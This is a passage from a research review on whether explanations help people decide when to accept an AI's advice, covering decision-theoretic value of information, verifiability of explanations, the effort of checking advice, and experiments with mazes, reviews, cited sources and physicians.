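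The pattern is clearer when comparing the plainest display with the one that had both separate assessments and explanations. For each percentage point gained in accepting correct advice, people lost 0.88 points in overriding wrong advice. A uniform rise in agreement would lower overriding by exactly one point. With an AI that is right three times as often as it is wrong, the loss would have to reach three points before accuracy stopped rising.

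Participants stood to benefit from agreeing with the AI more often, because their overrides did more harm than good. Across all conditions, they overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. The paper notes that agreeing more could lower accuracy if people were more reliable than the AI.

### Changes in discernment

In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, when the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation of its answer were right about 5% more often than people who saw only its answer and confidence. This does not fit the idea that explanations only increase agreement with the AI. But each person saw only eight wrong recommendations, so the difference is less than half a review per person and may be chance.

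Bansal and colleagues suggest another reason. Most people working alone could correctly judge the book reviews the AI got wrong, so participants would have noticed its mistakes and learned to rely on it less. In a sample of written comments, 30% of participants in the book task reported mostly ignoring the AI, compared with 23% in the beer task and 11% in the law-school task. But people who saw no explanation received the same wrong advice and the same feedback, so obvious mistakes alone cannot explain why people who saw explanations did better. The highlighted words may have made the mistakes easier to notice, or the explanations may have made people more cautious about all of the AI's advice.

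We cannot tell from the accuracy identity which of these possibilities is true, because it takes the two acceptance rates as given. Sensitivity rises only if people can use the explanation to tell which advice is wrong, either because it looks different when the AI errs or because it helps them work out the answer. Ten shaded words may not help someone judging a hotel review in either way. A later re-analysis examines whether the explanations in these two founding experiments contained enough information for people to do better.

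## How much information an explanation can add

The software that draws a heat map on a hotel review uses only the text and the classifier's answer, both of which the participant can already see. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025) use decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, to work out how much such an explanation could improve people's decisions. They apply their method to the hotel-review experiment and to the beer and book reviews.

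### The value of information

A *decision task* has four parts. The state is the fact the decision-maker does not know, such as whether the bakery owner would repay. The actions are the available choices, here approve or reject. The utility function assigns a score to each action in each state, and in most experiments a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The joint distribution gives the probability of each combination of state and signals, where a *signal* is anything the decision-maker sees before choosing, including the file, the AI's recommendation and the explanation.

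The *rational benchmark* for a signal is the average score of an ideal reasoner who sees it. This reasoner knows the joint distribution exactly, works out how likely each state is given the signal, and picks the action with the highest expected score. For a signal V, state s, action a and utility u:

R(V) = E[ max over a of E( u(a, s) | V ) ]

Someone who sees no signal can only choose the single action that scores best overall, which gives the baseline R(∅). The *value of information* of V is R(V) − R(∅).

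Suppose a bank has 100 applications of four kinds. The AI recommends approving only those with clean records, and its explanation gives the main reason for each recommendation.

| Applicants | Number | Would repay | AI's advice | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean record | 50 | 45 | Approve | Clean record |
| Missed payments, ordinary business | 20 | 2 | Reject | Missed payments |
| Missed payments, seasonal business | 10 | 6 | Reject | Missed payments |
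| Short time in business | 20 | 12 | Reject | Short time in business |

An ideal loan officer would then do as follows:

| What the officer sees | Best policy | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Approve everyone | 65 |
| Advice | Follow it | 75 |
| Advice and explanation | Follow it, but approve if the reason is a short time in business | 79 |
| File | Reject only ordinary businesses with missed payments | 81 |
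| File, advice and explanation | The same | 81 |

The advice is worth 10 correct decisions in every hundred, and the file is worth 16.

### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

The last two rows would be equal whatever the numbers. Hullman and colleagues prove this as their Proposition 1. If X is the input, Ŷ the AI's prediction and Z an explanation that a fixed procedure computes from those two, then:

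R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The explanation cannot make an ideal officer's decisions worse, because the officer can always ignore it. It also cannot improve them, because an officer with unlimited reasoning power could compute the explanation from the file and the advice. Any policy that uses the explanation, such as "approve if the reason is a short time in business", is therefore equivalent to one that uses only the file and the advice. For the same reason, the advice itself adds nothing for an ideal officer who has everything the AI had.

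The formal proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If someone can produce one signal from another without knowing the state, the derived signal is worth no more than the original in any decision task. Economists call the derived signal a *garbling*. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman concludes that the task determines the upper limit on performance, so replacing one feature attribution with another cannot raise it.

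### Why real people might still gain

The ideal reasoner knows exactly how every pattern in a loan file relates to repayment, and calculates without effort or error. Real loan officers do neither. Anyone who expects a feature attribution to improve decisions is therefore assuming that the user has limited knowledge or reasoning ability, and Hullman and colleagues want designers to state which limits they assume.

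A *misinformed* reasoner takes in the input imprecisely, like a loan officer skimming a long file. An explanation helps this person if it makes the relevant part easier to take in. A *misoptimizing* reasoner has accurate beliefs but doesn't reliably choose the best action, perhaps for lack of time. This person may get a better idea of how likely the advice is to be correct by comparing the AI's reasons with their own. Someone who knows nothing about either lending or the AI can't make this comparison, and would benefit only from an explanation that directly gave information such as the probability that the advice is correct.

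*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates the general idea with encrypted messages. In classical information theory, an intercepted message carries information about an opponent's plans even if nobody can read it. Decrypting the message adds nothing to that information, but it creates *usable* information for a reader with limited computing power.

But decryption recovers the whole message, while most explanations leave things out. The bank's explanation, "missed payments", omits that some of these businesses are seasonal. An officer who reads the explanation instead of the file can get at most 79 decisions right, two fewer than one who reads the file carefully.

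### Where the result does not apply

Proposition 1 assumes that the user can see the AI's inputs. When an officer cannot see the file, the explanation raises even an ideal officer's correct decisions from 75 to 79. This matters when an AI draws on thousands of variables and the user sees only a summary.

The result also fails if the explanation contains new facts about the case. For example, a language model might search court records and mention a lawsuit against the bakery that isn't in the file. It is less clear whether examples of earlier borrowers count as new facts. An ideal reasoner already has the evidence they provide about lending in general, but a real officer may learn a good deal from them.

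The utility function must also stay fixed. A reader of Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* imagined a loan officer who approves a rejected applicant after learning that the AI had marked the applicant down for job insecurity linked to being transgender. The officer learns nothing new about repayment from the explanation, but now has a reason to care about something else. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover tasks whose scoring leaves out something important.

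### Three measures of value

Hullman and colleagues define three quantities that researchers can compare.

The *theoretical value*, R(X) − R(∅), is the most that anyone could gain from information about the individual case. In the bank example, it is 16 points. If a task's theoretical value is close to zero, an experiment on that task cannot show whether an explanation works, because always choosing the same action would do almost as well as making the best possible use of the case information.

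The *human-complementary value* is R(X) − R(A), where A stands for the decisions people make without the explanation. R(A) measures how well an ideal reasoner could do after seeing only those decisions. Suppose experienced officers already approve everyone except applicants with missed payments. They are right 79 times, so the file could add only two more correct decisions, and the bank's explanation could add none by itself. For novices who approve everyone, the same explanation could add 14.

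*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes a similar point about advice. Better scores on a standard benchmark show that an AI's output has become more informative on its own, but the AI's usefulness as an adviser depends on how valuable that output is when combined with what the person already knows.

The human-complementary value splits into two parts. The *independent* part, R(A, Z) − R(A), is what the explanation could add if people had only their own decisions and the explanation. The *contextual* part, R(X) − R(A, Z), is the remaining information in the input, which an explanation can help people use only by leading them to read the input better. In a demonstration with chest X-rays, Hullman and colleagues estimated that the images held a good deal of information about heart problems beyond what radiologists' reports captured (about 0.12 on their scoring scale),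 but that the explanations independently held little of it.

An ordinary experiment measures the *behavioural value*, which is the difference in average score between people who receive the explanation and people who do not. It can be negative, and it can fall far short of the other two because people don't use all the information they have. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, estimated this shortfall for people judging whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, and people's unaided judgments contained about 15%. The judgments of people who had seen the AI's predictions contained only about 30%, so people lost more than half of the value in those predictions.

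### Re-analysis of the review experiments

Hullman and colleagues calculated these quantities for the hotel reviews of Lai and Tan and the beer and book reviews of Bansal and colleagues. The behavioural values, as changes in the share of correct answers, were:

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Heat map | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Hotel reviews | Two similar reviews | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
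| Hotel reviews | Random highlighting | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Book reviews | Words supporting the AI's answer | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.02 |
| Book reviews | Words supporting each answer | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Beer reviews | Words supporting the AI's answer | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.00 |
| Beer reviews | Words supporting each answer | −0.02 | −0.03 to −0.01 |

The adaptive and expert-written explanations for beer and book reviews also changed accuracy by no more than 0.01 in either direction.

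On hotel reviews, people's decisions without explanations captured about a fifth of the available information value. The heat maps and similar reviews held 40–50% of that value on their own, and 26–39% of what people's decisions lacked. On beer and book reviews, the explanations on their own held almost nothing that people's decisions lacked. Hullman and colleagues argue that this difference helps explain the results, and that running the same analysis beforehand would have predicted no benefit on beer and book reviews.

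The one exception was on book reviews, where highlights of the words that supported the AI's answer contained some information that people's decisions lacked. Bansal and colleagues also saw a slight sign there that explanations helped people catch the AI's errors, although the gain in overall accuracy was very small.

However, the prediction of no benefit doesn't strictly follow from the theory. An explanation with no independent value can still help people get more out of the text, and Hullman and colleagues attribute most of the potential gain on hotel reviews to this. People could have improved in this way on the beer reviews too. Bansal and colleagues had picked reviews with a clear sentiment, yet people who saw the AI's answer and confidence still misjudged 11% of them. Those people were presumably missing something in the text, and the explanations did not help them find it. The theory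 gives an upper limit on the gain, but predicting the actual gain also requires a model of how people read and reason.

### What random highlighting adds

Highlighting random words raised accuracy by 0.07, compared with 0.10 for the real heat map, and the two intervals overlap. The random highlights contained no information about which words mattered to the classifier or which words indicated a fake, so they should have had no effect if explanations helped only through the information they contain.

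Hullman and colleagues allow that an explanation could also improve decisions by leading someone to give the AI's prediction more weight. In the hotel review task, where participants rejected many correct answers, this would raise accuracy regardless of what was highlighted.

The acceptance rates suggest that random highlighting improved accuracy mostly by making people agree with the classifier more often. Participants who saw random highlighting accepted 73.4% of the classifier's answers. Accepting that share at random would give an accuracy of 67.3%, 5.4 points above the 61.9% achieved by people who saw the answer alone. More frequent agreement could therefore account for about five of the seven points gained. Participants' actual accuracy was about 69%, between one and two points above the random-acceptance figure, and the margin was about the same with the real heat map. By this measure,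 the real heat map increased agreement more than random highlighting did, but did not make people any better at choosing which answers to accept. Yet according to the re-analysis, the real heat map provides substantial independent information.

Highlighting of any kind might also make people read more closely. Lai and Tan found that participants shown random highlighting accepted correct answers significantly more often than wrong ones, while the difference was not significant for those shown the real heat map. But each person would have seen only two or three wrong answers on average, which is too few for a reliable comparison of the two groups.

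The random-highlighting result is consistent with Proposition 1, which concerns ideal reasoners. But it shows that when a task contains plenty of information people aren't using, better decisions are not evidence that they used the information in the explanation.

### Limits of the estimates

No two reviews are identical, so an ideal reasoner who knew the data could match each text to its label and score 100%. To avoid this, Hullman and colleagues sort similar reviews and explanations into groups and treat everything in a group as the same signal. They consider only groupings that perform almost as well on one half of the data as on the other, and choose the one with the highest benchmark.

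This *coarsening* weakens the claim that the benchmark is an upper limit, because people who read a full review may notice details that the grouping discards and could in principle beat the benchmark. Hullman and colleagues therefore recommend showing participants the coarsened material in any experiment that uses the method, but the participants in these two experiments had read the full reviews.

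The benchmark could also be too high. On hotel reviews, people's decisions scored about 0.1 above the baseline, which Hullman and colleagues put at about a fifth of the possible gain, so the full gain would be about 0.5. Half of the reviews in the dataset were fake, so the baseline was 50% and the ideal reader would score close to 100%, well above the classifier's 87%. Rounding makes this calculation very rough, but the grouping may still fit these reviews too closely.

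The data were also limited. The beer and book experiments each used only 50 different reviews. The hotel dataset did not include the explanations that participants saw, so Hullman and colleagues generated new ones from Lai and Tan's description.

They also knew the results of both experiments before they did the analysis. Two experiments with known outcomes are a weak test, and the gap in skill between people and the AI is also consistent with both results. People who are bad at spotting fake reviews lack information about them and also stand to gain from following a good classifier, so these experiments cannot separate the two accounts.

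### A test planned in advance

In a preregistered experiment, Guo and colleagues asked 421 people to estimate the prices of 12 houses from six features, then revise each estimate after seeing an AI's prediction. The researchers labelled two of the features only "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so participants could make little use of them. One AI used all six features, and the other used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the first AI's data so that the two were about equally accurate, with average errors of about 14%. The six-feature AI therefore offered more information that people lacked, but its predictions were not noticeably more accurate.

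One group of participants saw only the AI's prediction. A second group also saw a table of feature attributions from SHAP, a common method that divides a prediction among the input features. A third group saw the same table, with highlights on the features through which the prediction added the most information to what people already used. Guo and colleagues identified these features using price estimates they had collected beforehand from other people.

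With the six-feature AI, participants' average error fell by 5.96 percentage points when they saw the prediction alone, by 5.88 when they also saw the ordinary feature-attribution table, and by 6.94 when they saw the highlighted table instead. The ordinary table added nothing, and the highlighting added about one point. With the four-feature AI, error fell by only 5.31 points for people who saw the highlighted table, compared with an average of 5.96 across all three groups who used that AI. As the researchers had predicted, the highlighting worked better when the AI had more information to add.

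This experiment is better evidence for the information account than the re-analysis. But the researchers created the gap in people's knowledge by disguising two features, and they describe the study as a proof of concept. The screen also told participants that the highlights marked where the AI had information that people lacked. That message could have moved them closer to the AI's price whichever features were highlighted, and the experiment had no group with random highlighting to rule this out.

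## Checking the advice and what it costs

The information in an explanation helps only people who make the effort to use it. A loan officer whose AI recommends rejecting the bakery owner can work through the whole file, check the AI's reasons against it, or simply accept the recommendation. Two related theories start from this choice. One concerns whether the explanation lets people check the advice, and the other whether checking is worth the effort.

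### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify whether a particular answer is correct. For a single decision, they consider this more important than knowing how the AI arrived at the answer. An explanation that misdescribes the AI's process can still help if the user can confirm the answer with it. A list of every weight in a large linear model describes the process exactly, but nobody could use it to check one case.

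Their main example is a maze, where the AI answers yes or no to whether any open path leads from the entrance to the exit. Someone who sees only the answer has to either trust it or solve the maze themselves. If the AI also draws its path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. They then accept the answers that pass and solve only the mazes where the AI went wrong.

Suppose the AI is right on a share p of cases, the person alone is right on a share h, and checking always reveals whether the advice is correct. If the person solves the remaining cases with their usual accuracy, then:

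accuracy = p + (1 − p) × h

Fok and Weld imagine an image-labelling task with 1,000 possible labels and an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If people could check its answers perfectly, someone who is right 80% of the time alone would reach 82% with this AI, and someone who is right 50% of the time would reach 55%. Even a poor AI helps a little, because the person rejects its wrong answers. An 80% accurate AI would take a 70% accurate person to 94%. The gain shrinks if the AI errs on the same cases that people find hard, but the two together would still never do worse than either alone.

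Fok and Weld compare such tasks with *NP-complete* problems, which are computing problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, although a proposed solution is quick to check. The AI does the long search and the person does the short check. Mazes are not NP-complete, because a computer can solve them quickly, but the comparison holds for a person. Checking a proposed path can show that it works, but if the path crosses a wall, another path may still exist.

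A small change to the question can remove the benefit. Suppose the maze has three exits, and the AI has to say which has the shortest route. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the route to the recommended exit would not help, because the user would still have to find the other two routes. Drawing the shortest route to each of the three exits would help, though the user would have to trust that each route was the shortest to its exit.

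The same kind of explanation can also let people check the advice in one task but not in another. If the AI highlights a sentence from a trusted reference work, a reader can use it to verify the answer to a factual question. If it highlights words in a beer review, the rest of the text may outweigh them, so the reader can't tell from those words alone whether the review is positive. Nothing in the bakery owner's file can show for certain whether she will repay, since that depends partly on events that have not happened yet. Fok and Weld believe that in most decisions for which researchers have tested explanations, people cannot use the explanation to verify the advice.

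In such tasks, feature attributions not only give credible reasons for wrong recommendations but may also give a bad reason for a correct one, and an officer who notices the bad reason rejects good advice because of it. To avoid that mistake, the officer has to decide the case from scratch, so the explanation saves no work.

To support the theory, Fok and Weld tabulate 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, they credit explanations with complementary performance, meaning that people using the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. These five were a maze task, a trivia quiz, answering questions from Wikipedia, and two multiple-choice tasks with interactive rationales. Fok and Weld judge that the explanations in all five let people verify the AI's answer. In three other results, people with explanations also achieved complementary performance, but so did people who saw only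 the AI's answer and confidence. The remaining 21 show no complementary performance.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were published, and verifiability is partly a matter of judgment. For example, a written rationale failed on multiple-choice questions about long documents, while interactive rationales succeeded on similar questions. Someone who did not know the results might have classified the two the same way.

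### Reliance judged by outcome and by strategy

Under the usual definition, following wrong advice counts as overreliance even if nobody could have found the error by checking. Suppose the officer follows the AI's advice to reject two applicants with identical files, one of whom would have defaulted and the other repaid. By that definition, the officer relied appropriately in the first case and overrelied in the second.

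Fok and Weld call this usual standard *outcome-graded* reliance. They prefer a *strategy-graded* standard, under which accepting advice is appropriate whenever the AI can be expected to do better than the person. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time, an uncertain person who accepts one of the AI's rare errors has still acted reasonably.

Someone who knows only the AI's past accuracy can do no better than rely on either the AI or their own judgment, whichever has the better record, so they cannot outperform both. They can do better if they also know where the AI goes wrong. Experienced photographers, for example, override a camera's automatic exposure in snowy landscapes because they know that snow makes it inaccurate. Similarly, an officer who knows that the AI is cautious about approving might accept every approval and scrutinise only the rejections. Fok and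 Weld think that an explanation rarely improves on such strategies unless it helps people verify the advice.

Nearly all experiments measure overreliance by counting how often people follow advice that turns out to be wrong. This is a fair measure for a maze, because anyone can avoid the error by checking the maze carefully enough. In lending, some of the measured overreliance is bad luck that no explanation could prevent.

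### Solving, checking or accepting

People who can check AI advice may still choose not to. Many researchers attribute overreliance to cognitive biases or misplaced trust. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that it is partly a strategic choice. They suggest that people weigh, perhaps without noticing, the reward for a correct answer against the mental effort of getting one. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) gives simulated users three options: solve the task alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or use the AI and make the extra effort to verify its answer.

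One way to write the comparison is:

value of solving alone = B × h − s

value of checking = B × q − c − (1 − p) × s

value of accepting = B × p

Here B is the value of a correct answer to the person, h is the person's accuracy without the AI, p is the AI's accuracy, and q is the person's accuracy after checking. Solving the task takes effort s and checking takes effort c. The value of checking includes the last term because a person who finds an error still has to solve the task.

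Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 units, the AI is right 80% of the time, and people who solve the maze themselves or check the AI's answer are right 95% of the time. Solving a short maze takes 0.5 units of effort, and solving a long one takes 4. Following a drawn path takes 0.4 units in a short maze and 0.5 in a long one, while following written directions through a long maze takes 3.

| Situation | Solve alone | Check the AI | Accept |
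|---|---|---|---|
| Short maze, drawn path | 9.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| Long maze, drawn path | 5.5 | 8.2 | 8.0 |
| Long maze, written directions | 5.5 | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| Long maze, written directions, reward tripled | 24.5 | 24.7 | 24.0 |

In the short maze, people work through the maze with or without the explanation. In the long maze, a drawn path makes checking the advice slightly better than just accepting it, but written directions take too much effort to follow unless the reward is high.

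Checking is better than accepting when B × (q − p) is larger than the total effort of checking. A more accurate AI therefore gives people less reason to check. If the AI in the example were right 90% of the time, accepting would be worth 9.0 and checking a drawn path in a long maze only 8.6, so people would stop checking and accept the AI's remaining errors. Real people act on their beliefs about the AI's accuracy and the effort involved, which may be wrong.

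### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five studies with 731 online workers. Participants had to work out which of a maze's four possible exits connected to the start. Easy mazes were 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. Participants practised with feedback, then solved the test mazes without it.

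The main explanation highlighted a path to the recommended exit. When the AI was wrong, this path always went through a wall. Other participants received the path as written directions ("left, up, right, up…") or saw only the recommended exit. The table shows the differences in overreliance.

| More overreliance with | Than with | Mazes | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Highlighted path | Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
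| Answer only | Highlighted path | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Answer only | Highlighted path | Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Written directions | Highlighted path | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Written directions | Highlighted path | Hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| 1-cent bonus | 50-cent bonus | Hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

The estimates appear to be differences in log-odds, a common scale for yes-or-no outcomes. They can't be percentage points, because one interval in the paper runs up to 154. On the log-odds scale, 1.74 means that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were almost six times higher without the highlighted path. Someone who accepted half of the wrong answers without the path would accept about 15% of them with it.

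As predicted, the path made no clear difference in easy mazes but a large one in hard mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected a reduction in medium mazes too, but the interval for those includes zero. In an unplanned analysis, the path also raised overall accuracy in hard mazes. Written directions did no better or worse than the answer alone at any level of difficulty. The finding that they did no worse counts against the idea that any explanation makes people trust the AI more.

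The fourth study, with 114 people, varied pay. Every participant solved some hard mazes for a bonus of one cent per correct answer and others for 50 cents. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were about two and a half times higher with the one-cent bonus. The highlighted path also reduced overreliance in this new group, with an estimate of 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36), replicating the earlier result for hard mazes.

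In a smaller exploratory study, the highlighted path either stopped when it reached a wall or turned blue beyond it. None of the 15 people who saw the blue path accepted a wrong answer. With so few people, and only about three wrong answers each, the true rate of accepting wrong answers could still be a few per cent. But the result suggests that people rarely follow advice they know to be wrong.

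The last study measured roughly how much pay people would give up for an explanation. Participants chose between solving a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation as well for fewer credits, starting at 50. Over five choices, the second offer rose when they turned the explanation down and fell when they took it. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones (interval 5 to 29), and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions (10 to 28). But the path had not reliably reduced overreliance in medium mazes in the first study, so people may have been paying to save effort, whether or not it helped them catch errors.

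Vasconcelos and colleagues use the theory to explain earlier null results. Judging whether a review is positive is so easy that an explanation saves no work, and on law-school questions the explanation is about as hard to follow as the question. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos added that developers have few techniques for producing explanations that are much easier to check than the task is to do. The highlighted path was ideal in this respect. Real feature attributions explain only part of the AI's behaviour, and the researchers do not know whether their results extend to such explanations or to tasks with higher stakes.

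### Long tasks and ambiguous tasks

In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found a seemingly opposite result, that explanations reduced overreliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones. Two hundred people read short biographies and decided whether each one described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. All saw the AI's answer, and about half also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against it. The AI was right on 14 of 19 biographies.

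The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they judged a biography without the AI. If a is the share who chose the most popular answer, then:

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

The score is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when answers are spread evenly over the five professions. A biography on which 80% of people agree scores 0.25. The biographies the AI got wrong scored from 0.10 to 0.66.

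On the easiest of these biographies, people who saw highlights agreed with the wrong answer less often than people who did not. The difference shrank as difficulty rose and reversed on the hardest biographies. This interaction between explanation and difficulty was statistically significant for agreement (p = 0.039) but not for accuracy (p = 0.118). The two measures can differ because a person who rejects "surgeon" may still wrongly choose "physician". The evidence that the effect of highlights changes with difficulty is therefore fairly weak, and it comes from 14 biographies, of which each participant saw five with the AI's advice.

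"Hard" means different things in the two experiments. A hard maze takes a long time to solve, but it has one right answer, and anyone can recognise a path that goes through a wall. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but the text fits more than one profession. Zhang and colleagues call this second kind *decision difficulty*, and they suggest that an uncertain person has nothing to check the AI's answer against. For example, highlighting the words "patients" and "research" does not help a reader who cannot decide between physician and professor.

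The cost-benefit comparison is consistent with both results. A longer maze raises s, the effort of solving, while accuracy after checking stays high. An ambiguous biography leaves the effort about the same but lowers q, the accuracy a person can reach by checking. When q is no higher than the AI's accuracy, checking has no benefit, however little effort it takes.

In easy cases, highlights reduced overreliance on the AI in the biography task, but a highlighted path did not reduce it in mazes, probably because there was little overreliance on easy mazes to begin with. Among people who saw the answer alone, the estimate for easy mazes was 3.97 lower than for medium mazes, a very large gap in log-odds. In the biography task, the AI's advice led people into errors even on the easiest cases, so an explanation had errors to correct. This account fits both experiments, but neither varied both the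 length of the task and its ambiguity.

Assessing the bakery owner's loan may be hard both because the relevant facts are hard to find and because they are hard to weigh. An explanation that points to the two missed payments in a 60-page file saves the officer a search, but it doesn't help the officer decide how much those payments should count.

### Explanations that help without verification

Hullman and colleagues dispute the claim that explanations must be verifiable to be useful. They argue that it ignores what people can infer from how explanations, advice and the facts of the case tend to occur together.

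At the bank with 100 applications, for example, an ideal officer who cannot see the files still beats the AI by approving every applicant it rejected for having been in business only a short time, because most of them would repay. The explanation produces complementary performance even though the officer cannot use it to verify any individual recommendation.

Hullman and colleagues also point out that general information about the AI, such as its overall accuracy, can help people decide when to use their own knowledge. One example is the accuracy statement that raised scores in Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment.

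Fok and Weld say that verification comes in degrees. A defender of their theory could therefore argue that a reason that often accompanies mistakes verifies the advice a little, because it is some evidence that this recommendation is a mistake. But any explanation that helped would then count as partly verifiable, and the theory would no longer rule anything out.

A better reply is that the officer can use the reason only after learning how such applicants turned out, and most experiments show participants ten or twenty cases, often without telling them the right answers. A person can check a drawn path in the first maze they see. The accuracy statement did not make people more accurate than the classifier, and Fok and Weld's claim is about complementary performance. So the objection refutes the claim that only verifiable explanations can help, but verification may still be the main way explanations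 help people who have little experience with a particular AI.

### Cited sources as a means of checking

A language model can write an explanation for almost any answer, and the reader often cannot check it without outside information, which cited sources might supply. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, and showed them a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. The model's answers came with a written explanation, three clickable links, both, or neither.

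| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Wrong answers were more convincing than correct ones in the first row because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both correct and wrong answers, while sources raised agreement with correct answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as a working check should.

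Yet 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. People opened at least one source in about a quarter of the cases where they could, and they spent 2.1 minutes on the question in those cases, compared with 1.1 minutes otherwise. When the model was wrong, people who clicked were right 37.0% of the time and people who did not were right 24.2% of the time. People chose whether to click, so the links may not account for all of this difference. Although the linked pages were mostly accurate, most people who clicked on a source for a wrong answer still ended up wrong.

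A wrong answer can be easier to spot when its explanation contradicts itself. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. But only three questions had contradictions, and they may have differed from the others in other ways.

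A pilot test in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that people miss more errors when checking takes more steps. Each of 21 people reviewed one AI recommendation that broke one of the user's stated requirements and another that misreported a source. Six noticed the broken requirement, which they could find by comparing the recommendation with their instructions. Only one noticed the misreported fact, which required consulting the source.

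In the main experiment, with 180 people, some participants first answered two questions from the AI about their preferences. They then spent less time reviewing its recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. Although the exchange made the recommendations no harder to check, it may have made checking seem less necessary, because these participants also felt that the AI had understood them better.

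Putting the source on the same screen makes it easier to open. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Two evidence documents were one click away in the same window, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. Participants used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. Easy access probably helped, but participants also had five minutes per claim and a task that called for scrutiny. Every group could open the documents, so the experiment does not show how much the documents improved decisions.

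In that experiment, 83% of participants without a written explanation opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. The groups did not differ reliably in how often they used correct or wrong verdicts. This fits the idea that explanations can reduce the effort of checking advice without making the check better.

A source is useful as a check only if it exists and supports the answer. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that between 5% and 18% of the web links from several commercial systems did not open, and that the systems had invented between 3% and 13% of the links. Longer lists of links were no more reliable than shorter ones, and possibly less. Software can detect a dead link, but it is harder to establish whether a real page supports the answer.

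Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied this second problem with 46 physicians. Each answered 16 dermatology questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported the answer and could then change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones.

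The model was right on 92.9% of the questions where most physicians found at least one passage supporting its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. Physicians whose first answer was wrong switched to the model's correct answer 76.9% of the time when they saw support for it, and 34.0% when they did not. But when the physician was right and the model was wrong, physicians kept their correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases (34.8%) where they saw support for the model's answer, compared with 23 of 25 (92.0%) where they saw none.

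The physicians had checked whether a passage supported the answer, which is easier than checking whether the answer was correct. A passage can discuss the right disease or drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question, and Chanda and colleagues found that physicians did not reliably notice when that fact was missing. Following apparent support helps on average, since the model is usually right when the support seems good, but the errors this check misses are the most convincing ones.

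These figures come from only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not vary the quality of the passages. Physicians who already doubted their own answers may have been more inclined to see support for the model's. The study also had no group that saw the model's answers without passages, so the rise in accuracy could have come from the answers alone or from the chance to think again.

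## Mental effort, overload and the format of explanations

Checking AI advice takes effort, and so does reading an explanation meant to make checking easier. Researchers often blame mental effort when explanations fail to improve decisions, but they can mean quite different things by the term.

Suppose the bank's software explains its advice on the bakery owner with a bar chart of 40 variables. With *overload*, the officer works through the chart but loses track of the two missed payments. With *non-engagement*, the officer could have used the chart but barely looked at it. With *poor fit*, the officer reads the chart easily but has to translate it before using it, for example by turning bar lengths into an argument about whether the bakery can meet its repayments.

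Each problem has a different remedy. A shorter chart should help an overloaded officer, but not one who ignores charts. Making people study the chart for longer might help those who ignore it, but not those who need the same facts in words. Any of the three problems can leave accuracy unchanged, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart, such as how long people read, where they look and how demanding they find the task.

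### Cognitive load theory

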